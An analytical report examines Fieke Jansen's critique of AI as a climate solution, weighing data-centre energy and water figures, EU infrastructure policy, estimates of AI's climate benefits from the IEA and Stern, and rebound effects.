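# Fieke Jansen's critique of AI as a climate solution

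## Who is Fieke Jansen, and which claims about AI and the climate are in dispute?

Fieke Jansen is a researcher at the University of Amsterdam who studies the environmental costs of digital infrastructure and argues against presenting artificial intelligence as a solution to climate change. The disputed claim, "AI for climate" for short, is that AI will help power grids, factories, farms and transport waste less, and that this will cut emissions enough to justify the energy, water and materials AI uses. Governments, technology companies and consultancies all make versions of this claim. Jansen replies that the savings are still mostly promises, while construction of AI infrastructure is already under way.

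Much of what this report calls Jansen's critique is co-written. Jansen wrote its central text, *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of "Sustainable AI"* (2024), with Michelle Thorne, who has also written on digital infrastructure for the Green Web Foundation. It is a chapter in a collection on European industrial policy from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. The title borrows the phrase "predatory delay" from the writer Alex Steffen. The phrase means postponing climate action that is needed now, and Jansen and Thorne apply it to delay that people excuse with hopes of future technology.

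### From policing to data centres

Jansen started out in digital rights, which covers privacy, surveillance and civil liberties online. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Fieke Jansen*, her early jobs were at two non-profit organisations, Tactical Tech and Hivos, where she worked on data, privacy, digital security and human rights. She then did a doctorate at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab. Her thesis, *Data-driven policing* (2022), examined how relying on data affects police forces and their legitimacy, and did not deal with the climate.

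Jansen turned to climate issues during a Mozilla fellowship. In *Framing the climate crisis as a core digital rights issue*, Jansen recalls wanting to learn about every environmental harm that internet infrastructure causes, and then having to narrow the scope. Jansen instead tried to convince the foundations that fund digital-rights work that climate justice should concern them too. Jansen helped to steer a scoping study and seven issue briefs by outside researchers, and co-organised a meeting of funders in France. The reading list from that time is more about politics than engineering. It includes Max Liboiron's *Pollution is Colonialism*, a racial-justice critique of the European Green Deal, and a report on companies' climate pledges.

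For the research paper *The climate crisis is a digital rights crisis*, Jansen, Gülmez and colleagues (2023) held a workshop at a digital-rights event in Brussels and asked campaigners and policy makers what problems they saw where climate and technology meet. The participants talked mostly about the material side of digital infrastructure and less about business models and governance, though they knew these mattered. The paper also points out that technologies presented as climate tools are used to spread disinformation and to watch climate activists and land defenders, which a study of energy use alone would miss. In the same year, Jansen wrote about Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers environmental protection, for a collection from the Digital Freedom Fund (2023).

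Jansen founded the critical infrastructure lab at the University of Amsterdam with Maxigas Dunajcsik and Niels ten Oever. The lab studies how internet infrastructure changes who holds power and who depends on whose resources. Its programme includes conflicts over the water, energy and land that data centres use, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *The critical infrastructure lab*. The foundation supported the work with US$250,000. Jansen also co-leads the Green Screen Coalition, a group of practitioners and funders, mainly from digital rights, which held a two-day event on technology and climate justice in Berlin in October 2022, according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC).

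The latest large work in this line of research is *AI Infrastructures and Sustainability* (2026), a 371-page open-access book that Jansen edited with Anne Mollen, Sigrid Kannengießer and Julia Velkova. It collects media and communication research on economic concentration, social justice and AI's environmental impacts. In their introduction, *De-Centring Artificial Intelligence and Rethinking Sustainability* (2026), the editors ask their colleagues to study every stage of AI, from mining minerals to selling the product.

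Jansen is a scholar of power and institutions. The electricity and water figures in her chapter with Thorne come from other people's measurements, so each is only as reliable as the study that produced it.

### What a data centre is and what it uses

Data centres are large windowless buildings full of server racks, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024) described them when announcing a panel on the subject organised by Jansen and the researcher Corinne Cath. Servers are computers that do work for other computers. When someone puts a question to a chatbot or opens a file stored "in the cloud", servers in a data centre do the processing and send back the result. Cloud computing means renting those machines over a network instead of owning them.

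The machines turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so operators need to cool them, and many cooling systems evaporate fresh water. Jansen told the University of Amsterdam in 2026 that three data-centre towers planned in Amsterdam could together use as much electricity as all the city's households. The lab and four other organisations sent a letter about the plan, and their coalition sought legal advice on whether the permitting procedure was lawful.

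Water use is harder to measure, and fewer than a third of data-centre operators reported theirs when Jansen and Thorne wrote in 2024. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, evaporated 700,000 litres of clean fresh water in Microsoft's data centres. That figure covers one training run of a model that is now very old, so it is a poor guide to how much water a present-day system uses.

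Computing hardware also harms the environment before anyone switches it on and after someone throws it away, through mining, chip manufacture and electronic waste. This is its embodied impact, as distinct from the impact of running the machines. It explains why Jansen does not accept low electricity use as proof that computing is green. A more efficient chip may need less power for each calculation, but it still has to be manufactured, and the older chip it replaces often becomes waste.

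Jansen and Thorne also point to health studies around electronic-waste sites in Lagos, in Guiyu in China and in the West Bank, and argue that communities in poorer countries carry a disproportionate share of the damage. This concern is known as environmental justice, which covers who bears the harm, who benefits and who has a say in the decision. They call AI's use of fossil fuels and water "a question of environmental justice and democratic participation" and reject the view that engineers alone can settle it.

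Jansen looks beyond carbon to the framework of planetary boundaries, in which scientists identify nine processes of the Earth system, such as climate change, biodiversity loss and nutrient cycles, and set a limit for each. Crossing a limit raises the risk of large environmental change but does not make collapse certain. Ben Guirat and Mühlberg (2025) write in *Resistance Technologies* that at least seven of the boundaries have already been crossed. Under this framework, a data centre running on wind power can still do badly on water, land and metals.

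### The claim as its supporters make it

Supporters of AI for climate emphasise speed. In June 2024 Julie Sweet, head of the consultancy Accenture, published "3 Ways to Harness the Power of Generative AI for the Energy Transition" with the World Economic Forum. A month later the European Commission, the EU's executive, described how digital infrastructure could decarbonise energy and mobility under the heading "Accelerating the Green Transition". Jansen and Thorne cite both as examples of such claims but give no emission-saving figure for either. This weakens their account, because a claim with no quantity, date or baseline is hard to refute, and readers of the chapter cannot tell how much AI's supporters are promising. The chapter does report that Boston Consulting Group, Accenture, McKinsey and similar firms expected 20 to 40 percent of their 2024 consulting revenue to come from advice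 on generative AI, and that many of them were focusing on sustainability.

Internet engineers start from a similar premise. In *What are we sustaining, the internet or the planet?*, a 2025 post for the Public Interest Technology Group (PITG), Jansen describes an analysis of a 2022 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Participants assumed that digitisation is crucial to economic and social progress, and that the internet can make transport, construction, manufacturing, farming and energy more sustainable. They discussed how to run the network itself on less, and cleaner, power, but not how much internet people need.

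Jansen and Thorne call all this "the latest incarnation in a long line of tech-solutionist thinking". Tech-solutionism means treating a social or political problem as one that new technology can solve, and so overlooking other remedies. They argue, for example, that using AI to spread pesticides more efficiently makes farmers dependent on large technology companies and takes attention away from reforming agriculture. Tech-solutionism is compatible with green growth, the view that an economy can keep growing while its environmental damage falls, because if technology can reduce the damage, there is no need to ask whether growth should slow.

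The phrase "sustainable AI" causes some confusion because people use it for two different things. *The Problem of Sustainable AI* distinguishes using AI for sustainable goals from controlling the harm AI does. A company can make its data centres cleaner without showing that its products cut anyone else's emissions. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) centres the debate on whether AI's capacity to help with climate change outweighs its use of energy, water and minerals. The paper asks both camps to give up their extreme positions and look at evidence from several disciplines.

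### The twin transition and Europe's plans to build

EU policymakers call this hope the twin transition, the idea that the shift to digital technology and the shift to a green economy support each other. The European Green Deal, the climate programme that the Commission launched in 2019, included digital technology among the means to its environmental goals. EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, noted in *Locating climate justice in digital rights work at the EU level* (2024) that the EU treats sustainability and digitalisation as twin pillars. Thorne said in a talk to digital-rights campaigners that in these agendas "technology is sold as a solution".

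Since then the emphasis has moved towards building AI infrastructure. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended a law on cloud and AI. The Commission then published its AI Continent Action Plan, a roadmap for European leadership in AI that includes "AI factories" and "gigafactories", sites where businesses and researchers can use very large amounts of computing power. The tech sovereignty package followed in June 2026. It contains a new Chips Act and the proposal most relevant here, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

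The proposed Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to meet the Union's capacity needs by 2035. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2030 as the date for the tripling. The University of Amsterdam writes of tripling the number of data centres, which differs from tripling capacity because one new site can hold as much equipment as many old ones. The Act would work mainly by speeding up development, with a simpler permit procedure in designated "acceleration zones", according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

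The Commission's memorandum opens with economic security, sovereignty, resilience and competitiveness, and its reasons are mostly not about the climate. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. The Commission argues that having too few data centres in the EU forces European firms to send critical work through foreign infrastructure. The "twin green and digital transition" appears later, in a passage about fitting the Act to existing energy policy. When the Commission calls data centres sustainable, it mainly means that they are energy-efficient. Arthur Cox adds that the package treats data centres as "flexibility providers" that could adjust their demand to help the grid.

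None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council of member states must agree on the text, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Members of Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), from the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, includes a negative second opinion on the analysis behind the proposal, although the Board allowed work to proceed on a version submitted in April. A separate agreement to speed up data-centre construction is in preparation, and a leaked draft makes its green commitments voluntary, as Euronews reported in *EU wants more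 data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

Others in Brussels share Jansen's view. In their EUobserver article *The mirage of EU techno-solutionism to the climate crisis* (2025), Claire Fernandez of EDRi and Katharina Wiese of the European Environmental Bureau called it a "false assumption" that the digital and green transitions always reinforce each other. The article is not an independent check on that view, because Fernandez co-authored the 2023 workshop paper. It also misidentifies Microsoft's carbon emissions as carbon monoxide, so it is not a safe source of figures.

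### Jansen's argument in three steps

Jansen and Thorne begin by saying that AI has a poor record of delivering environmental benefits, and they ask for evidence that it is decarbonising society instead of speeding up oil and gas extraction. They cite Vlad Coroama, a specialist in the sustainability of information technology, who says the sector has "chronic potentialitis", meaning that it keeps announcing what it could do but seldom does it.

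The second step is that the expansion is real. Jansen and the Commission agree on this, because tripling capacity is the Commission's declared aim, but they disagree about whether it is a good idea. Ten Oever, speaking for himself in the University of Amsterdam interview, said that the prize for winning the computing race with the United States and China would be "a ruined planet".

The last step is that the uncertain promise helps to justify the real expansion. Jansen and Thorne write that AI's boosters defend its environmental harm by pointing to its benefits. A civil-society statement published by EPIC, a US privacy organisation, likewise says that talk of "green AI growth" often serves to justify more computing infrastructure. Both are critics' descriptions of the other side. The Commission's memorandum is better evidence because the Commission itself is proposing to build, but it supports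 only a modest version of the point. Sustainability makes the expansion easier to accept, but the Commission's case rests mostly on sovereignty and competitiveness, which would still be reasons to build without the climate promise.

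## Why does Jansen say AI is not a climate solution, and do the figures bear this out?

Jansen and Thorne's chapter focuses on three beliefs that they call myths: that AI is immaterial, that it will speed up the move away from fossil fuels, and that it is a climate solution. They argue that these beliefs create a "policy vacuum", in which politicians wait for technology and put off measures that already work.

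### How predatory delay is supposed to work

The delay starts with a promise that AI will soon cut emissions in areas such as farming or electricity supply. Officials who believe this accept today's pollution as temporary and postpone or weaken other measures. The delay is "predatory" because businesses that those measures would have hurt keep making money. This can happen without anyone lying, since an engineer can sincerely expect a breakthrough that never comes. Jansen and Thorne also argue that AI is hardly necessary. They say its role in the solutions of Project Drawdown, an organisation that assesses climate measures, is limited, "if needed at all".

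The argument lacks a documented case of a government dropping a specific measure because it expected AI to do the job. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi comes closer. He reports that Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended weaker targets for 2035 partly because of data-centre growth, and that US utilities cite data centres when they keep coal plants open for longer. But AI's demand for electricity caused those delays, not faith in its future benefits, so the examples support the complaint about AI's expansion better than the complaint about its promises.

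### The myth that AI is immaterial

Jansen and Thorne write that data centres used 4 percent of the EU's electricity in 2022, and that by 2026 the figure would be "a third more", at almost 150 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each). They took both numbers from a 2024 forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the passage, which puts consumption in 2022 at slightly below 100 TWh. The rise to almost 150 TWh is therefore 50 percent, as S&P Global (2024) reported. The chapter understates the growth its source forecast, perhaps because the extra 50 TWh is a third of the 2026 total.

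Jansen and Thorne's starting figure for EU data centres is a bigger problem. Kamiya and Bertoldi's 2024 report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Energy Consumption in Data Centres and Broadband Communication Networks in the EU*, estimated that these centres used only 45 to 65 TWh in 2022, or 1.8 to 2.6 percent of total EU electricity use. Jansen and Thorne cite this study for Ireland's share but do not mention that it contradicts their EU figure.

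Later figures support the lower estimate. REGlobal reproduces a newer IEA estimate of 70 TWh for Europe in 2024, and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects growth of just over 45 TWh by 2030. The total would then be about 115 TWh for the whole of Europe, so the forecast of 150 TWh for the EU in 2026 was almost certainly far too high. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) gives the current EU share as 2.5 percent.

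The growth is real but very uneven. EU data-centre capacity is on course to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030, according to The Irish Times. Ireland's data centres used a fifth of the country's electricity when the chapter came out and now use 22 percent, according to The Next Web's *The EU is asking households to cut electricity use during peak hours*.

The IEA's latest global figures are in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. Jansen and Thorne give growth of 20 to 40 percent a year, which is too high for data centres in general but too low for those that specialise in AI, where consumption rose by 50 percent in 2025.

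Data-centre emissions are still fairly small. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts them at around 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5 percent of global emissions from burning fuel. This figure excludes backup generators. The IEA now expects around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation. AI causes only part of this, because data centres also store files and stream video. Joshi cites an IEA estimate that AI accounts for about 15 percent of data-centre demand, though the agency calls this estimate highly uncertain. Joshi also cites a calculation by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that AI systems emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025.

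Jansen and Thorne also say that large AI providers underreport their data-centre emissions "by 660 percent", but underreporting cannot exceed 100 percent. They cite a Guardian article whose headline gives emissions as "probably 662% higher" than the companies claim, or about 7.6 times as high. Such a gap can arise without false accounts because, as Joshi explains, companies buy renewable-energy certificates and subtract them from their emissions, even where the local grid burns gas.

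The chapter's best-known figure on water use is half a litre for every 10 to 50 ChatGPT responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. It comes from a 2023 paper by Pengfei Li and colleagues about the GPT-3 generation of models. Jansen and Thorne do not say whether the figure includes only water used at the data centres or also water used by power stations.

The figure per response is certainly out of date, but whether it is now too high or too low depends on the task. Because the water is used for cooling, water use per response should rise and fall roughly with energy use. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten annually in recent years. But video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A short chatbot reply today probably uses much less than 10 millilitres of water, while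 a long agent task could use more than 50. In 2025, Google published an estimate for a single chatbot query. Joshi objects that it leaves out longer queries, images, video and the company's total, and the total is what matters to a town that shares its water supply with a data centre.

Jansen's claim that AI depends on physical resources holds despite the chapter's faulty numbers. The IEA says that by 2027 a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The chapter exaggerates how much of Europe's electricity data centres use, but a national or continental average is a poor guide to their share in a place like Dublin.

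### The myth that AI will speed up the transition

Jansen and Thorne argue that AI prolongs the use of fossil fuels through both the electricity it consumes and the customers it serves.

Part of their case is "air-booking", in which a data-centre operator reserves a much bigger grid connection than it needs, for example 100 megawatts when it will use 30 for the next few years. The grid company has to keep the rest free, so a factory or housing estate that wants to switch from gas to electricity may have to wait. The unused capacity also makes the grid look fuller than it is, which strengthens the case for building more. The chapter's source for this is a blog post by Julia Velkova, later one of Jansen's co-editors.

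The IEA confirms that operators "often oversize their grid connections initially", but gives the more innocent reason that they fill their buildings with servers gradually. Either way, other users have to wait. Jansen and Thorne interpret the practice as a way to create a story about shortage, but they offer no evidence of intent.

Their evidence on gas is weaker, at least for a chapter about European policy. The article they cite on new gas-fired power stations is about the United States. They say that such stations shorten the lives of people nearby, but the article they cite for this is about deaths from coal. The IEA does expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation at data-centre sites by 2030, again mostly in the United States. EU data centres reported to the Commission that renewables made up 87 percent of their energy consumption, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's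 *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. However, only about 36 percent of eligible sites reported, and operators with good figures have more reason to do so. If the 87 percent includes purchased certificates, it also reflects operators' contracts more than which power stations were running.

The other part of Jansen's case is the sale of AI to oil companies. Jansen and Thorne write that AI spending in oil and gas will double to $2.7 billion by 2027, but their footnote quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $1.5 billion in 2024 and $2.9 billion in 2027. The $2.9 billion figure is the better one to use, because it comes from the source's wording and is closer to double. They also cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which more than 92 percent of oil and gas companies were investing in AI or planned to within two years. This is weak evidence, because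 a vague plan counts the same as a large contract.

Even $2.9 billion is tiny next to the more than $400 billion that the IEA says the largest technology companies invested in 2025. But spending is a poor measure of harm, because cheap software that helps find an oil field can lead to a lot of oil being burned. Karen Hao's 2024 reporting for the Atlantic is more useful. As Jansen and Thorne summarise it, Microsoft earned hundreds of millions of dollars by selling AI to companies such as ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell to speed up exploration and extraction. The resulting emissions were tens of millions of tonnes, several times what Microsoft's carbon-removal work dealt with.

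This shows that AI companies help oil companies extract oil, but not how much oil would have stayed in the ground otherwise. Some of the spending may even reduce emissions, since the IEA lists finding methane leaks at oil and gas sites as a use that is good for the climate. Jansen and Thorne say there is "abundant evidence" that AI is accelerating extraction, but they present one investigation, a market forecast and a survey. They ask the other side to show what AI has changed in practice, and their own claim should meet the same standard.

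### The myth that AI is a climate solution

Jansen and Thorne say that claims about AI's climate benefits are often unsubstantiated, or leave out the damage done in achieving them. They quote Vlad Coroama's phrase "chronic potentialitis", which suggests that promised benefits repeatedly fail to appear. This is a fair hypothesis, but the chapter doesn't count how many past promises failed.

To take the pesticide example, suppose a sprayer with a camera recognises weeds and treats only those. The farmer uses less pesticide per hectare, and the seller reports an environmental gain. By Jansen and Thorne's argument, the sprayer also reduces the chance of a switch to farming that needs much less pesticide in the first place. Whether that is true depends on the farm and on agricultural policy. A government could subsidise smart sprayers and reform farming at the same time, and the chapter gives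 no case where the sprayers hindered reform.

### The case that AI will save more than it emits

The best-known estimates of AI's climate benefits are much more detailed than anything in the chapter. *Energy and AI*, an IEA report from April 2025, estimates what would happen if companies widely adopted existing AI applications. The IEA's examples include better control of heating and cooling, which can save around 10 percent of a building's energy, better routes and driving, which save 5 to 10 percent in transport, and a better fuel mix in cement production, which improves efficiency by over 2 percent.

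These savings total 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is four times what data centres would emit in the agency's central scenario and three times their emissions if AI grew very fast. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives the saving as around 5 percent of energy-related emissions in that year. The estimate leaves out any scientific breakthroughs AI might produce, so it could be too low.

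The effect depends entirely on adoption, however, and the IEA says there is "currently no momentum" to ensure it. Without the right conditions, the total effect "could be marginal", and rebound effects could cancel it if, for instance, people gave up trains for self-driving cars. A year later, the IEA still found that energy companies were not taking full advantage of AI, mostly because they lacked digital skills. According to an account of the agency's findings in RiEnergia, both the fear that AI will greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it are overstated.

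Stern, Romani and colleagues are more optimistic in *Green and intelligent* (2025), published in *npj Climate Action*. Nicholas Stern is a climate economist at the London School of Economics, and most of his co-authors work at the consultancy Systemiq. They estimate that by 2035 AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They compare this with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from the electricity that all data centres would use.

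Much of the method concerns how quickly people take up cleaner products. New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues grade each product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. They combine the grades into a weighted score, which corresponds to a point on the S-curve and so to a market share. They grade each product for 2035 twice, with and without AI's help, and convert the difference in market share into avoided emissions. For electricity and shared cars, they also estimate direct efficiency gains.

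| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Avoided in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Raise the load factor of solar and wind by up to 20 percent | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make alternative proteins tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as meat | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | Increase car sharing, improve batteries and place chargers better | 0.5–0.6 |

The food estimate is the most speculative. In the most ambitious case, alternative proteins take 27 to 50 percent of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. The conclusion does not depend on this estimate, because electricity and cars alone would save 2.3 billion tonnes, more than the highest estimate of data centre emissions. The electricity figure matters more, because without it the low estimate of savings drops to 1.4 billion tonnes, less than the 1.6 billion that data centres might emit.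 A load factor is the share of its maximum output that a plant delivers, and for a wind farm it depends mostly on the weather. Better forecasting can recover power that the grid would otherwise waste, but a 20 percent gain in load factor worldwide looks generous.

Stern and colleagues estimate data-centre emissions cautiously. They assume that data centres run on average grid electricity and do not credit them for renewable-energy contracts. Even their lowest estimate is slightly above the IEA's current projection. More seriously for a comparison with Jansen, they do not count rebound effects or AI's influence on "emission-intensive activities", such as helping an oil company drill. Their data are not openly available. Stern had already made the optimistic case in *Green and intelligent* (2024), a guest post on Google's sustainability site, though the paper's listed funders are a public research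 council and two climate foundations.

### Promised savings and measured ones

Both estimates compare two hypothetical versions of 2035. To observe a saving, someone would have to measure emissions after a factory or power grid adopted AI, then do the harder task of estimating what they would have been without it.

It is easy to leave out what would have happened without AI, as Google did in a claim about rooftop solar. Google offers a tool that uses computer vision to estimate how much sun a roof gets. Its 2025 environmental report said the tool would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, around 6,000 times what running it emitted. Joshi read the footnotes and found that the 6 million tonnes covered all the emissions the solar panels would avoid. Many of the households would presumably have bought panels anyway, so only the emissions avoided by the others can be attributed to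 the tool.

Google also used to say that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Joshi traced this to a 2021 blog post by Boston Consulting Group, which had extrapolated from its "experience with clients". Stern and colleagues also criticize the estimate, noting that it and a similar one from Microsoft and PwC were not peer reviewed, did not disclose their full methods and came from companies that sell AI.

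For the audit, Joshi collected 154 claims of climate benefit from eight sources and recorded the strongest evidence given for each. Only 26 percent cited a published academic paper, 29 percent cited corporate publications, and 36 percent cited nothing. Even the IEA had some poor references, including a website with no named authors for its claim that AI cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5 percent.

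These percentages describe only the eight sources, not the whole industry, and four of the eight came from Microsoft. Joshi did not examine the modelling behind the large estimates, and accepts that some examples rest on measured reductions. The audit also misdescribes Stern's result as a 36 percent reduction in emissions, when the paper says AI would move the three sectors 36 percent closer to an ambitious target.

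The audit is also not independent support for Jansen, because the organisations that commissioned it include the Green Screen Coalition, which Jansen co-leads, and the Green Web Foundation, where Thorne is director of strategy. In *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax*, Thorne announced that 74 percent of the claims were "unproven". These are the claims that cited no published paper, and some of them may well be true. The audit does show that companies and institutions have been making these claims without showing their evidence. Jansen and Thorne said something close to this in 2024, with much less evidence.

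### Predictive and generative AI

The chapter's biggest weakness is that it uses "AI" for both predictive and generative models. A predictive model that forecasts tomorrow's wind takes weather data and returns a few numbers. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text, images or video and generally need far more computing power. Joshi cites scenarios from the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as other AI in 2030.

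In Joshi's audit, 150 of the 154 claims of climate benefit were about what the report calls "traditional" AI. The other four all came from a 2023 Microsoft document, and one of them was that a coding assistant makes programmers faster. The audit found no case of a consumer chatbot leading to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the non-profit Climate Change AI, writes in a post that Joshi quotes that we can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses a lot of energy.

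The 150 to 4 split is not entirely clean, because Joshi put narrow generative systems in the "traditional" group, including models that propose new chemical structures and chatbots trained only on climate reports. Systems like these could produce some of the discoveries Stern and colleagues hope for, such as new proteins and batteries. The audit also stopped collecting claims in October 2025, so it does not cover what newer general-purpose models might contribute.

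The claim that "AI is not a climate solution" is too broad if it includes software that finds methane leaks or helps a grid use more wind power. The narrower claim, that these uses do not justify a huge expansion of data centres for chatbots and video, is much easier to defend, and even someone who accepts the IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes can still agree with it. But the chapter also raises objections that low electricity use does not answer. The weed-spotting sprayer also runs on a small model that uses little electricity, and Jansen and Thorne object to it because of who controls the equipment and what kind of farming it keeps going.

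## Would more efficient and greener computing be enough?

Jansen thinks that better chips, better cooling and clean electricity would not make computing harmless. *The problem is growth* (2023), a short essay in the collection *Eaten by the Internet*, argues that the damage is caused by the industry's dependence on continual expansion, which these improvements don't change.

The essay explains this dependence with an old industry belief that a network's costs rise in proportion to its size while its value rises much faster. Jansen calls the rise in value exponential, but under Metcalfe's law, the rule behind this belief, value grows with the square of the number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the network roughly quadruples the possible connections. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because companies still have a strong reason to add users,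 devices and data, all of which need equipment.

Jansen regards efficiency, renewable energy and carbon offsets as ways to keep this expansion going, and calls the hope behind them "the myth of green capitalism". Jansen writes that there is "little evidence" that businesses can grow without doing more environmental damage, but does not test that claim in the essay.

### What the internet's engineers proposed

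Jansen's most detailed evidence comes from the Internet Architecture Board's December 2022 workshop on the internet's environmental impact. *Governing infrastructures*, a set of slides from 2025, describes Jansen's thematic analysis of 26 papers written for the workshop, which grouped their recurring ideas into themes. Jansen left out a 27th paper, which Jansen had co-written with Maya Richman. The method follows the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, who holds that any proposed solution already contains a view of what the problem is.

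The engineers agreed that climate change threatens human life, that the internet's share of emissions is growing and that making hardware does damage. They also thought that nobody had accurate enough figures on where the network uses energy. Their first proposal was therefore better measurement, followed by renewable power and several ways of running the network differently:

- Carbon-aware routing would send data along paths where the equipment runs on cleaner electricity.
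- Scheduling would hold back tasks that can wait until wind or solar power is plentiful.
- Sleep mode would switch off devices that the network does not need at that moment.

Engineers themselves recognise the limits of these ideas. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards, and its *A Sustainable Internet* (2025) expects carbon-aware routing to have "limited immediate effect". Most wired equipment draws nearly as much power when idle as when busy, so moving traffic from a router to a greener path barely reduces the electricity that router uses. Internet providers' income usually depends on how much traffic they carry, so the hope is that they would buy cleaner power to attract more traffic.

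Another difficulty is that network operators build for peak traffic, as Arkko, Perkins and Krishnan (2024) describe in *Report from the IAB Workshop on Environmental Impact of Internet Applications*. When traffic reaches the network's capacity, even for an instant, operators add equipment, and electricity use then stays higher although average traffic has barely changed. Workshop participants suggested moving traffic away from the peaks to delay the next upgrade. But if the peaks keep rising, operators will still have to upgrade, which is close to Jansen's point.

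### The question Jansen finds missing

Jansen mainly objects that the engineers did not ask how much internet people need, or what harm providing it does. In the PITG post on the study, Jansen explains this by citing Corinne Cath, who writes that engineers imagine the internet as an inherent good that depends on "uncurbed growth". People who believe this will look for cleaner ways to carry more traffic without asking whether it is worth carrying.

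The workshop's official report suggests that Jansen overstates the gap. Arkko and colleagues list "aiming for sufficiency", or meeting needs with less total use, among the useful tools. They say improvements should perhaps aim for usefulness to society as well as speed and capacity, and they want more research on how advertising contributes to the internet's carbon footprint. One of the papers was called "Frugal Computing". In her slides, Vesna Manojlovic, who works for the internet registry RIPE NCC, warned the workshop about an "efficiency myth" and gave the Jevons paradox as the reason (Manojlovic 2022). She also proposed, according to her article for RIPE Labs, that the digital sector cut its energy and material use by 10 percent a year.

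Jansen was describing the dominant view, so some dissent doesn't contradict the description. But the slides don't include a count of papers by position, which makes it hard to tell how dominant the view was. The organisers had also decided in advance that the workshop would not settle public policy or discuss it at length, which explains some of the silence. Jansen accepted part of this in an early version of the study, where Jansen and colleagues attributed the narrow range of solutions partly to most participants being network engineers (Frenzel, Jansen and colleagues, 2023, *Digital infrastructures and environmental justice*).

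Jansen calls the result a scalar mismatch, Max Liboiron's term for a remedy that does not act at the scale of the problem. "Scale" here means more than size. Sleep mode reduces the power a router uses at night, but if the harm comes from a business that earns more as traffic grows, putting every router in the world into sleep mode would not change that business.

The preprint *A scalar mismatch* goes further and argues that sustainability has become "a justification regime for the internet's existence and growth". A justification regime is a shared set of reasons that makes an activity look legitimate. For example, because a video call can replace a flight, the network that carries the call seems green, and expanding it starts to look like climate policy.

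The workshop report gives this some support, saying that the internet's role in improving other areas of society "must not be diminished". But the same passage also calls for counting the emissions of the whole system, including flights, which is sound accounting. The report also acknowledges that the internet can increase emissions by making it easier to buy things. Papers from an engineering workshop can show how engineers talk about growth, but to show that sustainability is what justifies the growth, Jansen would need evidence from the companies and governments that decide to build.

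Jansen brought the argument to other scholars of internet governance in the position paper *From growth to scarcity: Can Internet Governance meet the ecological crisis?* (2025). The Internet Society Foundation (2025) places the paper in political ecology, which studies how power shapes the use of nature. In slides from the same year, Jansen contrasts thinking about infrastructure that assumes infinite resources, abundance and optimisation with thinking that starts from reduction, limits and redistribution. The essay *Sustainable and Equitable Infrastructures* (2025) expresses the same contrast through the architect Bill Reed's distinction between "doing things better" and "doing better things".

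Jansen and the engineers can favor nearly the same technology. In 2023 Jansen praised Solar Protocol, a group of solar-powered servers that serve a website from wherever the sun is shining, which is very close to carbon-aware routing. Jansen likes the project because it challenges the norm of growth, so the disagreement with the engineers is mostly about how much computing there should be.

### How a saving disappears

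The rebound effect is the share of an expected efficiency saving that is lost when lower costs lead people to use more. Suppose a data centre uses 100 units of energy to complete 100 tasks, and new equipment cuts the energy per task by 40 percent. With the same number of tasks, it would use 60 units and save 40. If lower costs raise the number of tasks to 125, it uses 75 units and saves only 25. The extra tasks use 15 of the 40 units it would have saved, a rebound of 37.5 percent.

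If the number of tasks doubles, the data centre uses 120 units, 20 percent more than at the start. The saving disappears once the number of tasks grows by about 67 percent, to about 167 (100 divided by 0.6). Beyond that point the rebound exceeds 100 percent, which economists call the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

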